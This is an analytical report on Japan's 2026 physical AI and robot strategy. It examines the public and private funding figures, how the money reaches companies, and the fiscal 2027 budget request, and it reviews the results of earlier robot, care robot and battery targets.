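Nearly all humanoid makers are now Chinese, and they can buy parts from Chinese suppliers or make their own. The safest customers for Japanese parts makers are robot makers that want to avoid Chinese suppliers, but those sell few robots so far.

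Whole robots would count fully toward the target, but at 3 million yen each, reaching 20 trillion yen would require 6.7 million robots a year, 32 times Japan's production in 2025. A takeover could provide part of that output, as SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robot business suggests, but no Japanese maker of multi-purpose robots is yet large enough to supply much of the rest.

Selling parts to foreign robot makers and building robots in Japan can support each other. Foreign orders would let a Japanese hand or motor factory produce more than domestic demand alone would allow, which would make Japanese robots cheaper too. The two conflict when a supplier has something new, such as a durable hand at a tenth of the usual price. The supplier would earn more by selling the hand to everyone, but Japan would be more likely to reach its 30% target if only Japanese robot makers could buy it for the first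 few years. The government could pay the supplier for this exclusivity, but the supplier might then lose its chance to set the world standard.

Sales rankings will show fairly early whether Japan has a serious maker of whole robots, at least in humanoids. Galbot ranked fifth in the third quarter of 2026 with about 800 robots, or 5% of shipments. IDC (2026) expects world shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, about ten times Counterpoint's forecast for 2026. If shipments grow at a steady rate between those years and the fifth-largest maker still has a 5% share, a Japanese company will need to ship about 8,000 humanoids in 2028 to reach the top five.

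## The public and private money behind the target

Four sums, ranging from 387.3 billion yen to 370 trillion yen, recur in coverage of Japan's robot plans. Parliament has approved only the smallest. The two largest are projections that combine public and private money, and the companies included are not obliged to spend anything.

| Sum | Who pays | Period | What it buys | Status in December 2026 |
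|---|---|---|---|---|
| 387.3 billion yen | The state | Fiscal 2026 | First year of the national AI model | Approved |
| Up to 1 trillion yen | The state | Five years from fiscal 2026 | The whole model project | Only the first year approved |
| 10.5 trillion yen | The state and companies | To fiscal 2040 | Robots, parts, AI models and robot purchases | Projection |
| Over 370 trillion yen | The state and companies | To fiscal 2040 | 62 products and technologies in 17 fields | Projection |

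Each sum is largely part of the one below it. However, some state spending on computing for the national model may fall outside the 10.5 trillion yen, because the Cabinet Office counts data centres under a separate item of 32.7 trillion yen in the July draft of the growth plan.

Some headlines blur public and private money, such as The Business Times' *Japan's PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040* correctly called the same figure a projection. A summary by the Prime Minister's Office gives another figure, 80 trillion yen for "physical AI and semiconductors". This is roughly the sum of 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI and 68 trillion yen for chips, so physical AI accounts for only about an eighth of it.

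### One project takes most of the AI budget

The 387.3 billion yen pays for the national model that Noetra and AIST are developing. According to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, all AI-related items in the fiscal 2026 budget come to 502.7 billion yen, up from 196.9 billion the year before. Funding for the model is 77% of that total and exceeds the entire increase. METI set aside 230 million yen for a programme on digital and robot system technology, the same as the year before.

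The project is also part of a 1.2 trillion yen package for AI and chips, which METI books in the government's energy account. The ministry labels the model as green spending, and one of its official goals is to help cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. Officials calculated this figure by multiplying current emissions from industry, transport and buildings by the percentage that AI might save in each, based on International Energy Agency estimates. The figure is a guess at what all AI in Japan could save, and the share that would come from a robot model is unknown.

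The 1 trillion yen is an upper limit. Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* that payments after the first year depend on progress. If the project receives the full amount, 612.7 billion yen remains for the other four years, or about 153 billion a year. That is about 40% of the first year's budget, although the large computing centre is not due to open until 2028.

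Under METI's evaluation plan, experts check the project's direction every quarter. About twice a year, they also hold a stage-gate review to decide whether to approve the next budget request or payment. METI promises to publish the results, apart from confidential details. The ministry will also track how much the participants themselves invest, but in April it had not yet set a target for this. Without a target, the state could pay for nearly everything and still count the project as a success.

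### What the 10.5 trillion yen covers

Officials estimated the 10.5 trillion yen mainly by asking large companies and industry bodies about their investment plans. Where there were too many companies to ask, or the plans didn't reach far enough into the future, they extrapolated from market growth. To estimate the state's part, they used what the Cabinet Office calls mechanical assumptions, which depend on how quickly a technology moves from research to mass production. They have not published how much the state would pay, and they expect to revise the total as they draw up each budget.

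Physical AI makes up less than 3% of the 370 trillion yen. Video games get 24.5 trillion yen, more than twice as much, over a shorter period.

The projected 10.5 trillion yen of investment in physical AI covers research and factories for robots, parts and AI models, as well as public orders for robots and purchases by private customers. The total is surprisingly small for such a broad list. If the 10 million robots planned for 2040 cost 3 million yen each, customers would have to spend 30 trillion yen, nearly three times the whole projection. Even if nothing were spent on research or factories, 10.5 trillion yen would allow only 1.05 million yen per robot.

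The investment figure seems inconsistent with the target of deploying 10 million robots. Officials may have counted some robots under other items, such as next-generation warehouses or food machinery, but those two add up to just 1.8 trillion yen. They may also have calculated the investment before they settled on the target.

The expected growth in investment doesn't match the targeted growth in robots either. Even if public and private investment in fiscal 2026 is only 0.4 trillion yen, barely more than the budget for the national model, it would have to grow by less than 8% a year to reach a cumulative total of 10.5 trillion yen by fiscal 2040. The number of robots in the published targets grows by about 33% a year after 2030.

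The government also expects the 10.5 trillion yen to have an economic effect of 144.4 trillion yen. Officials calculated this by adding the extra production they expect from the investment, the orders this creates for suppliers, and the spending of everyone who earns more as a result. Calculations of this kind usually assume that suppliers can find enough workers to fill those orders, which is doubtful here because the plan is a response to a labour shortage. The Cabinet Office warns against adding up the effects of different items because they overlap.

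### A comparison with Tesla

The Japanese government projects that the state, robot makers, parts makers and customers will together spend 10.5 trillion yen over 15 years, an average of 0.7 trillion a year. According to METI's January slides, Tesla alone spent around 2.4 trillion yen on research, plant and equipment in 2024, over three times that average.

Little of Tesla's money went into robots, but the comparison gives an idea of what large-scale manufacturing costs. Tesla invested about 16% of its revenue that year. If Japanese robot makers had sales of 20 trillion yen in 2040 and invested the same share, they would spend 3.2 trillion yen that year, almost a third of the 15-year projection. They could put some of this into foreign factories, which the projection mostly leaves out, but then Japan would gain less from the 30% share.

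METI's slides also list Nvidia as investing about 75 trillion yen over four years. This is misleading because Nvidia's 2025 announcement was about the value of the AI equipment that it and its partners planned to produce in the United States, which is closer to sales than to investment.

### Public programmes in China, South Korea and the United States

Foreign governments' robot programmes are hard to compare with Japan's because most also cover other technologies. In March 2025 China announced a state-led fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, or about 22 trillion yen, over 20 years. That averages 1.1 trillion yen a year, but the money is also for other fields, such as quantum technology and hydrogen. The city of Beijing also set up a 10 billion yuan fund for robots, and Shenzhen announced one of the same size for AI and robots. Together these two are worth about 440 billion yen,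 slightly more than Japan's 2026 budget for the national model. However, such funds mostly buy stakes in companies over several years, and the cities may get some of the money back.

In its January 2024 robot plan, South Korea projected more than 3 trillion won (about 0.3 trillion yen) of public and private investment by 2030. In November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung announced a further 6 trillion won (about 0.63 trillion yen) over five years for physical AI in robots, cars, ships and other products. Japan's model is to receive up to 1 trillion yen, also over five years, so South Korea is not outspending Japan, at least on these headline figures.

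The United States had no comparable national robot programme at the end of 2025. It relied mainly on private capital, research grants and military orders. In September 2025 its Commerce Department opened an investigation that can lead to tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery. For Japan, tariffs could matter more than American subsidies, because most of the 20 trillion yen would have to come from exports.

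### How the money reaches companies

The state can pay for a project in full, share the cost or reduce a company's taxes. These methods draw in very different amounts of private money:

| Method | Work that 1 billion yen of state money supports | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, all costs paid | 1 billion yen | Noetra's national model |
| Subsidy of two thirds | 1.5 billion yen | Smaller companies in GENIAC |
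| Subsidy of a half | 2 billion yen | Large companies in GENIAC |
| Tax credit of 40% | 2.5 billion yen | Profitable companies that do research |

Under a commission, METI gives money to NEDO, which hires companies to do work the state has defined. This makes sense for a model that competitors are supposed to share, since no single company would want to pay for it. But the companies risk little of their own money, so their participation is weak evidence that they expect the project to succeed.

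Subsidies are a better test, because a company has to fund the rest itself. They can still be hard to trace in the budget. In its supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, for example, METI supported robot foundation models through a programme for post-5G communications systems. The strategy's policy package also promises help with factories that mass-produce robots and key parts, but the Cabinet Secretariat gives no amount or subsidy rate.

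The ruling parties' tax outline of December 2025 proposed the 40% tax credit for research in a few strategic fields, including AI and advanced robots. The credit would suit profitable companies such as Fanuc or Yaskawa. A loss-making start-up owes little or no corporate tax, so it would gain little or nothing from the credit at first.

Government orders are the only form of support that requires a finished robot. For now, these orders are small and mostly for research. For example, the fiscal 2026 budget includes about 6.8 billion yen for research into unmanned combat vehicles that use AI.

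If the state paid half of the 10.5 trillion yen, its share would average 350 billion yen a year. It is already spending more than that on the national model alone. Total investment will therefore have to exceed 10.5 trillion yen unless public spending falls after 2026 or the state pays more than half.

### The request for fiscal 2027

METI has asked for far more money for the year from April 2027, but news reports differ on how much:

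| Report | METI's total request | Part under the new investment quota | Part that includes robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji Press, 20 August | 7.73 trillion yen | 4.53 trillion yen | 1.43 trillion yen, with chips and other purposes |
| The Star (from Bloomberg), 1 September | 7.8 trillion yen | 6.31 trillion yen | 2 trillion yen, with AI and chips |
| Xinhua, 4 September | 5.70 trillion yen | 4.53 trillion yen | – |

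The figures come from Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*, The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) and Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD* (2026). They differ most likely because the lower ones leave out special accounts, such as the energy account that pays for the national model. None of the three reports gives a figure for robots alone, and most of the money will probably go to chips, judging by the 2026 budget.

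The increase is also smaller than it looks. Prime Minister Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, so METI included costs in this request that it would normally have sought later. The AI and chip package for 2026 was 1.2 trillion yen in the main budget, or 1.5 trillion including the previous supplementary budget. The request for 2 trillion yen is about a third more than the larger figure.

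Supplementary budgets have helped fund robots. The one for fiscal 2025 included 438 billion yen for AI, and the Cabinet Office lists shipbuilding robots and care technology among that budget's measures. The first one for fiscal 2026, which parliament passed in June, included nothing for robots. According to Xinhua's *Japan parliament enacts 3.11 trln yen extra budget for FY 2026* (2026), it consisted of a 2.5 trillion yen reserve mainly for high energy prices, 513.5 billion yen for electricity and gas subsidies, and 100 billion yen for local governments. In October the government was considering a second one, for disaster relief, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant neuen Nachtragshaushalt für Katastrophenhilfe*.

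The Cabinet should approve the draft 2027 budget by the end of December, and the government wants parliament to pass it by the end of March. It would be a good sign if the draft included separate funding for robot factories or robot purchases. If Noetra's model is again the only large robot item, the government will still be paying mainly for software and leaving it largely to companies to break the deadlock over mass production.

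### Is the state picking winners?

Critics of industrial policy argue that officials are bad at predicting which companies and technologies will succeed, and that support often goes to whoever has the best connections. Some of their evidence comes from Japan. Richard Beason and David Weinstein found in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996) that the government gave a disproportionate share of its support to slow-growing industries between 1955 and 1990. They found no sign that the support made those industries more productive.

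The July draft includes a more recent warning about Japan's share of the world chip market, which has fallen from about half to less than a tenth. Officials blame this partly on trade friction with the United States, but also on Japan's insistence on doing everything itself. A national AI model built by Japanese companies could repeat that mistake, although the government does plan to work with foreign research institutes.

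The objection applies most strongly to Noetra, because one group of companies receives most of the AI budget. It is weaker for GENIAC, which supports many competing teams, and for subsidies that let customers choose the robot.

Officials reply that other governments are doing the same. *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), from the Cabinet Office and METI, describes growing policy competition from the United States, China and the European Union. That alone is a poor reason to spend money, because the other governments may be wasting theirs too. The deadlock between makers and customers is a better reason, since a temporary subsidy could start a market that later runs without help. There is also evidence that targeting can work. Nathan Lane's research found that the heavy industries South Korea's government supported in the 1970s grew faster than others and kept their advantage after the support ended.

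### Can Japan afford it?

Japan's public debt is about twice the size of its economy. AsiaOne's *Japan budget requests swell to pandemic-era scale under Takaichi* (2026) linked Prime Minister Takaichi's spending plans to the highest government borrowing costs in three decades. Ministries requested a record 143 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, including 12 trillion under the new quota, which has no ceiling. The Cabinet's July policy guidelines did not clearly mention reducing the deficit, according to Japan Today's *Japan OKs economic policy blueprint focused on aggressive spending shift* (2026).

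Debt payments for fiscal 2027 are set at 36.64 trillion yen, or about 100 billion yen a day, so the national model's first-year budget would cover less than four days of them. The strain on public finances comes from supporting 17 fields at once, not just robotics, while pension and health care costs also rise.

Takaichi responds that Japan has suffered from "excessive austerity" and too little investment. Her government expects faster growth to raise tax revenue without higher rates, and promises to limit spending so that debt keeps falling relative to GDP. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Invest 3,500 Trillion Won in Growth Strategies Including Physical AI* reported that the government will manage the growth money separately from other spending. That could make the money easier to track, but the government still has to repay whatever it borrows.

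The promise depends heavily on interest rates. Japan's debt is twice its GDP, so each percentage point by which the average interest rate exceeds economic growth adds about 2% of GDP to the debt each year, before any new deficit. The government hopes GDP will reach nearly 1,100 trillion yen in 2040, which would require growth of about 3.5% a year, including inflation. For the 2027 budget, the Finance Ministry assumes an interest rate of 3.8%. The ministry usually assumes a cautiously high rate, and many older bonds still pay much less, but Japan has to replace those bonds over the years in which it wants to spend the 10.5 trillion yen.

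The government wants to help companies plan by funding projects for several years at a time and relaxing a rule that normally limits such funding to three years. Longer commitments would make it easier for a robot maker to build a factory. METI's regular reviews are meant to let the government stop failing projects, but longer commitments would make that harder. Even these commitments would probably not last until 2040, and most of the planned robots are due after 2030, when a different government may have to find the money for them.

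## What Japan's earlier robot strategies achieved

In 2015 the Japanese government wanted the robot market to grow from 660 billion to 2.4 trillion yen within five years. The market fell far short of that target, and robots didn't spread as widely as expected under a second plan in 2019 either. Officials drew on their explanation of these failures in writing the 2026 strategy.

### The targets for 2020 and the results

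The *New Robot Strategy* (2015) of the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, a group of ministers under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, promised a "robot revolution". Robots were to spread from car and electronics plants to small factories, shops, care homes, building sites and farms. Most fields had a numerical target for 2020:

| Field | Starting point | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
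| Robots for manufacturing | 600 billion yen | 1.2 trillion yen | About 770 billion yen in 2020 |
| Service robots | 60 billion yen | 1.2 trillion yen | At most 328 billion yen in 2022 |
| Care robots in Japan | – | 50 billion yen | About 2 billion yen, by a narrow private estimate |
| Computer-guided construction | – | 30% adoption | About 80% of eligible national works in fiscal 2020 |
| Self-driving tractors | Not in use | In use on farms | On general sale from 2018 |

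The provisional English translation mistakenly gives the manufacturing target as 120 billion yen instead of 1.2 trillion, and mislabels the 50 billion yen target for care robots as one for surgical robots.

The manufacturing figure seems to cover all sales by Japanese makers, at home and abroad. They shipped robots worth 590 billion yen in 2014, according to JARA, very close to the starting point. Production peaked at 1.02 trillion yen in 2022 and fell to 892 billion in 2023, according to JARA's *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* (2025). In 2025, five years after the deadline, production was about a fifth below the target. The weaker yen probably raised the later figures, because makers export around 70% of their robots.

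That export share also made the target a poor test of the policy. The government wanted more robots in Japanese workplaces, but manufacturers could have reached the 1.2 trillion yen target by selling to car plants in China. Demand abroad was strong. Factories worldwide installed about 541,000 industrial robots in 2023, three times as many as ten years earlier, while the value of Japan's robot output rose by only about half between 2014 and 2023.

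The target for service robots required growth of about 65% a year from 2014. The 328 billion yen in the table is little more than a quarter of that target, even though it includes drones, sales abroad and two extra years. By 2025 JARA was warning that foreign service robots were taking over the Japanese market and that Japan exported very few of its own.

The construction target was the clearest success. The land ministry commissions national civil-engineering works, so it could specify machines guided by digital plans and reward contractors that used them. The technology was also easier to develop than a general-purpose robot, since an operator usually stayed in the cab. Local governments, which had less money and expertise, were much slower to adopt it.

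Some targets are almost impossible to check. Officials wanted robots to handle about 30% of picking, sorting and checking in logistics and 25% of assembly work in large companies, but no regular national statistic measures either share. They also wanted productivity in services to grow by 2% a year instead of 0.8%, but the pandemic distorted the 2020 figures so much that they are of very little use for judging the effect of robots.

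### The 2019 plan to adapt workplaces to robots

In July 2019 the government adopted a plan for social change through robots. It relied more on the idea of a "robot-friendly environment" than on market targets. Companies would change their workplaces to make tasks easier for robots, rather than build robots that can cope with any workplace.

A cleaning robot that works on several floors, for example, could use a camera and an arm to press lift buttons, but a radio link to the lift is cheaper and more reliable. If ten robot makers and ten lift makers share a common standard, each company adapts its product once, which makes 20 adaptations instead of up to 100 separate links between their products. Companies drew up shared rules for such links, and in 2022 they founded an association to promote robot-friendly buildings.

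The idea of adapting surroundings to suit robots also covered food packaging, shop shelves and warehouse pallets. It was sensible, and officials still count the trials among the earlier plans' successes. The standards made robots easier to adopt but gave no one a reason to place a large order. A building owner has to pay for the changes before the robots arrive, and an owner with two cleaning robots has little reason to refit every lift.

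In 2020, the target year, Naoko Mori of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry wrote in *ロボット産業を取り巻く近況* that the robot revolution could hardly be said to have happened. Companies announced new robots and trials almost every week, but many closed their robot businesses within a few years because no large market developed.

In its *ロボットアクションプラン* (2023), NEDO counted more than 30 public-private development projects since 2015. It found that robots had improved but still didn't match what workplaces needed. Developers had concentrated on single technologies or machines and given too little attention to the whole system and the customer's daily work. NEDO responded with another plan, looking ahead to 2035.

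### The government's explanation

In the 2026 strategy, officials attribute the shortfall to Japan not developing enough systems integrators able to automate difficult work in new fields, and not creating enough demand to let makers maintain stable production and services. In its January slides, METI more bluntly describes demand as too small to sustain a production line.

Problems with integrators often start before anyone has chosen a robot. *今後のロボット政策について* (METI robot policy office, 2025) describes small manufacturers that leave all the planning to the integrator. Some ask for everything at once, get a very high quote and give up. Others end up with a system their staff can't operate. If nobody on site understands the robot, workers may go back to doing the job by hand after a short stoppage or when a new part is introduced. Meanwhile, the integrator spends its time on basic advice instead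 of engineering.

The same slides include a success at Arikawa Seisakusho, a metal-pressing company in Kanazawa that couldn't find enough press operators. It put two collaborative arms on an 80-tonne press, and output from pressing rose by 9%. The company had hired nobody in the two years before, but it hired seven people in the three years after, some of them attracted by the robots they saw on a factory tour. This is one company, picked by the ministry as a good example, but it suggests that robots can help small employers compete for staff.

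The government had already identified the shortage of integrators in 2015. Its strategy that year called for immediate measures to raise their number and quality, and set the goal that the integrator market should grow faster than the robot market. The shortage remains, but the 2026 strategy doesn't explain why those measures failed or compare the 2020 targets with the results.

Weak demand at home is also only a partial explanation. Universal Robots, the leading maker of small collaborative arms, started in 2005 in Denmark, whose market is far smaller than Japan's. It sold to small factories worldwide, including in Japan. Japan's Fanuc had already shown an industrial robot that could work beside people in 2004.

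Mori suggests that the know-how of Japanese makers may have held them back. They had perfected arms for fenced, predictable production lines, while small companies needed arms for places where people walk around and things change. This possibility is awkward for the government, which now expects experience with industrial robots to be Japan's main advantage in physical AI. That experience helps makers build reliable joints and run a service network, but it didn't help them see early what small companies wanted.

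JARA adds that Japanese developers tended to start with a technology and then look for a use. It also says that rental and service companies often buy service robots and supply them to the final user, and that Japan has too few such companies. Makers used to selling directly to car plants have to learn to sell through these intermediaries.

### What is new in 2026 and what is not

The main change is that officials now want large buyers to commit to repeated orders and public bodies to buy robots regularly. The earlier plans mostly funded development and trials in the hope that customers would follow. The new approach addresses the cause officials identified, and the construction example suggests that it can work where the state is the customer. It is less certain to work in shops and care homes, where the state can only make robots cheaper or less risky to buy.

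The strategy has two new ideas about robot integration. Workers would set up and adjust simple robots themselves, using ordinary language, so that fewer jobs need an expert, and AI companies would move into integration. The regional support networks, training and shared examples are much closer to what the government tried before.

Faster installation would greatly reduce the number of engineers Japan needs. Having 10 million robots in use would require customers to buy about 2.8 million in 2040. By a rough calculation, Japan would need 112,000 engineers for installation alone if each robot took one engineer two weeks to install, but about 11,000 if each took a day. The strategy sets no target for the number of integrators or for installation time, although both would be easy to track.

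Much of the plan's supply side resembles what officials proposed in 2015. They wanted robots made from interchangeable modules and aimed for more than 1,000 compatible products. They expected robots to learn for themselves and real-world data to become a source of profit. They also warned that Japan could fail commercially despite its craftsmanship. Robots can now do much more of what those officials hoped for, so some of these ideas may have come too early. But where the government failed to carry out a good idea the first time, it needs a better plan for doing so now.

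### Care robots, from subsidy to bedside

The strategies gave care more attention than most fields, and researchers have studied the results in unusual detail. From 2013 the government paid companies to develop simple, affordable devices for lifting, moving, toileting, bathing and monitoring people. Officials avoided expensive humanoids because they thought care homes could never afford them.

The state then subsidised robot buyers as well. A supplementary budget for fiscal 2015 included 5.2 billion yen for care homes, initially capped at 3 million yen per home. So many applied that the health ministry cut the cap to 927,000 yen. Prefectures ran their own schemes, which initially paid up to 100,000 yen per device and later up to 1 million yen for lifting and bathing equipment.

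In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care providers, only about one in ten had introduced any care robot. In a later health ministry survey of residential homes, 30% had monitoring devices, about 11% had bathing aids, about 10% had lifting aids and 0.5% had toileting aids. Lifting and toileting aids spread far less than monitoring devices, although those are the tasks where care workers most need physical help.

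A typical monitoring device is a sensor in or near the bed that alerts staff when a resident gets up. It saves night staff many trips to check on people who are asleep. It doesn't move, so it would not meet METI's definition of a robot, which requires a drive system. Monitoring devices are the most successful "care robots", but their success is little evidence of how well care homes will accept multi-purpose robots with arms.

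The anthropologist James Wright watched staff use more ambitious machines in a nursing home in Kanagawa, south of Tokyo, and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Hug, a machine that lifts people out of bed, was heavy to wheel between rooms and took up time that carers would otherwise have spent with residents. The carers stopped using it within days. Pepper, SoftBank's talking humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it, repeat its instructions and copy its movements. Paro, a robot seal meant to comfort people with dementia, was more popular, but one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, which made more work for the staff.

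Wright concluded that the machines created work instead of saving it. Better AI would solve some of the problems he saw. A current language model could make Pepper far less repetitive, and carers would do less pushing if a lifting machine could drive itself to the right room. The machine would still need space beside the bed and a carer to prepare the resident. One home can't represent the whole country, but Wright could see whether the robots were being used. Adoption figures don't show this, because a home that keeps its Hug in a cupboard still counts as having a lifting robot.

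In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used 2017 survey data on 860 nursing homes to study how robots affect staffing. Well-run homes may find it easier both to keep staff and to buy equipment, so the economists used differences in robot subsidies between prefectures instead of simply comparing homes. Homes in prefectures with generous subsidies are more likely to have robots however well they are run, so staffing differences that follow the subsidies are more likely to come from the robots. This works only if those prefectures didn't also help their nursing homes in other ways.

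The economists found that care homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff. The increase came from carers and nurses on flexible contracts, and the homes also had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload, perhaps including fewer night shifts.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), by the same three economists, followed homes over time. Employment and staff retention again rose with robot adoption, especially with monitoring devices. Homes that adopted robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure sores. This is probably the best evidence that care robots are worth buying.

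This is much weaker evidence that robots reduce the number of carers Japan needs. A home with 50 workers that adopts robots and increases its staff by 3% to 8% employs two to four more people. That eases the shortage if they would otherwise have left care work, but only moves it if they came from another home. The studies and Wright's fieldwork also conflict less than they first appear to, because the benefits came mainly from sensors and the frustration mainly from machines that touch or entertain people.

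The government is now counting on some reduction in care staff. Since April 2024, certain private care homes can employ 0.9 carers instead of one for every three residents, if they use technology and show that neither the care nor the workload gets worse. Most providers are far from being able to make this 10% reduction. If every provider in Japan did, it would free about 215,000 of the 2.15 million carers the country had in fiscal 2022, a little over a third of the 570,000 extra carers the health ministry expects Japan to need by 2040.

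Officials also want 90% of care providers to use digital tools or care robots by 2029, up from about 30% in 2023. Record-keeping software qualifies, so a care home could count toward the target without having any robots.

### A world share target for batteries

METI set a similar target for batteries in its August 2022 battery strategy. It called for Japanese companies to have the capacity to make 600 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year by 2030, including 150 gigawatt-hours in Japan. METI expected the 600 gigawatt-hours to be 20% of the world market.

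As with robots, Japanese companies led the early market for lithium-ion batteries but did not keep their lead. By METI's figures, their share of those used in cars fell from about 52% in 2015 to 21% in 2020, as Chinese and Korean competitors built much larger factories. METI hoped to regain market share with solid-state batteries, a new type that it expected to reach full commercial use around 2030.

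By 2024 Panasonic, the largest Japanese maker, supplied only about 4% of the batteries in the world's electric cars. The domestic goal looked more achievable, because in September 2024 METI approved subsidies for projects that would raise planned capacity in Japan to about 120 gigawatt-hours a year. But in 2025 Nissan cancelled one subsidised plant in Kyushu, and Toyota postponed another, because demand for electric cars was weaker than they had expected. The 20% share looks unachievable in the little time left unless demand shifts strongly towards Japanese makers.

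Even if Japan reached its goal of 150 gigawatt-hours of battery production at home, that would be only 5% of the market METI expected, and factories abroad would have to supply the rest of the target. The battery program also shows that subsidizing a plant does not guarantee its owner customers, which is a risk for Japanese robot factories too.

Batteries are in some ways a harder business than robots. One cell can often replace another, which gives the largest and cheapest producer a strong advantage. A robot also needs installation, repairs and local support, so Japanese robot makers may have a better chance of competing. But Japan had a large share of the battery market early on, and it has almost no share of today's humanoid robot sales.

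### How far the record applies to 2040

A few missed targets are a weak basis for a forecast. Governments often set ambitious goals to prompt companies and ministries to act, and the 2026 strategy allows fourteen years, compared with five in the 2015 strategy. If Japanese robot production keeps growing at its average rate since 2014, about 4.4% a year, it will reach the 2015 strategy's target of 1.2 trillion yen around 2031, eleven years late.

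The record also comes mostly from a time when robots could do much less. A shop that turned down a robot in 2018 because it couldn't handle unfamiliar packaging might buy one that can. The earlier failures are therefore very weak evidence of how good the technology will be in 2040.

The earlier strategies are more useful as evidence about obstacles that a better AI model doesn't remove. Care homes will still depend on fees set by the state, small companies will still lack people who can plan a robot system, and buildings will still have steps and narrow doors. Cheaper and more capable robots reduce each of these problems, but the government had years to work on them and made slow progress. Its forecasts of robot numbers are more credible where it buys the robots or pays for the work, as it did in construction, than where it has to persuade thousands of small businesses.

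The choice of measure has also caused confusion before. The 2015 strategy put Japan's share of the world industrial robot market at about 50% in 2012, while NEDO's survey gives 66% for 2022. The two sources are almost certainly counting different things, because together they imply a 16-point gain in ten years, while METI says the share has been declining in recent years. If officials change the method again before 2040, they could report progress towards 30% that never took place.
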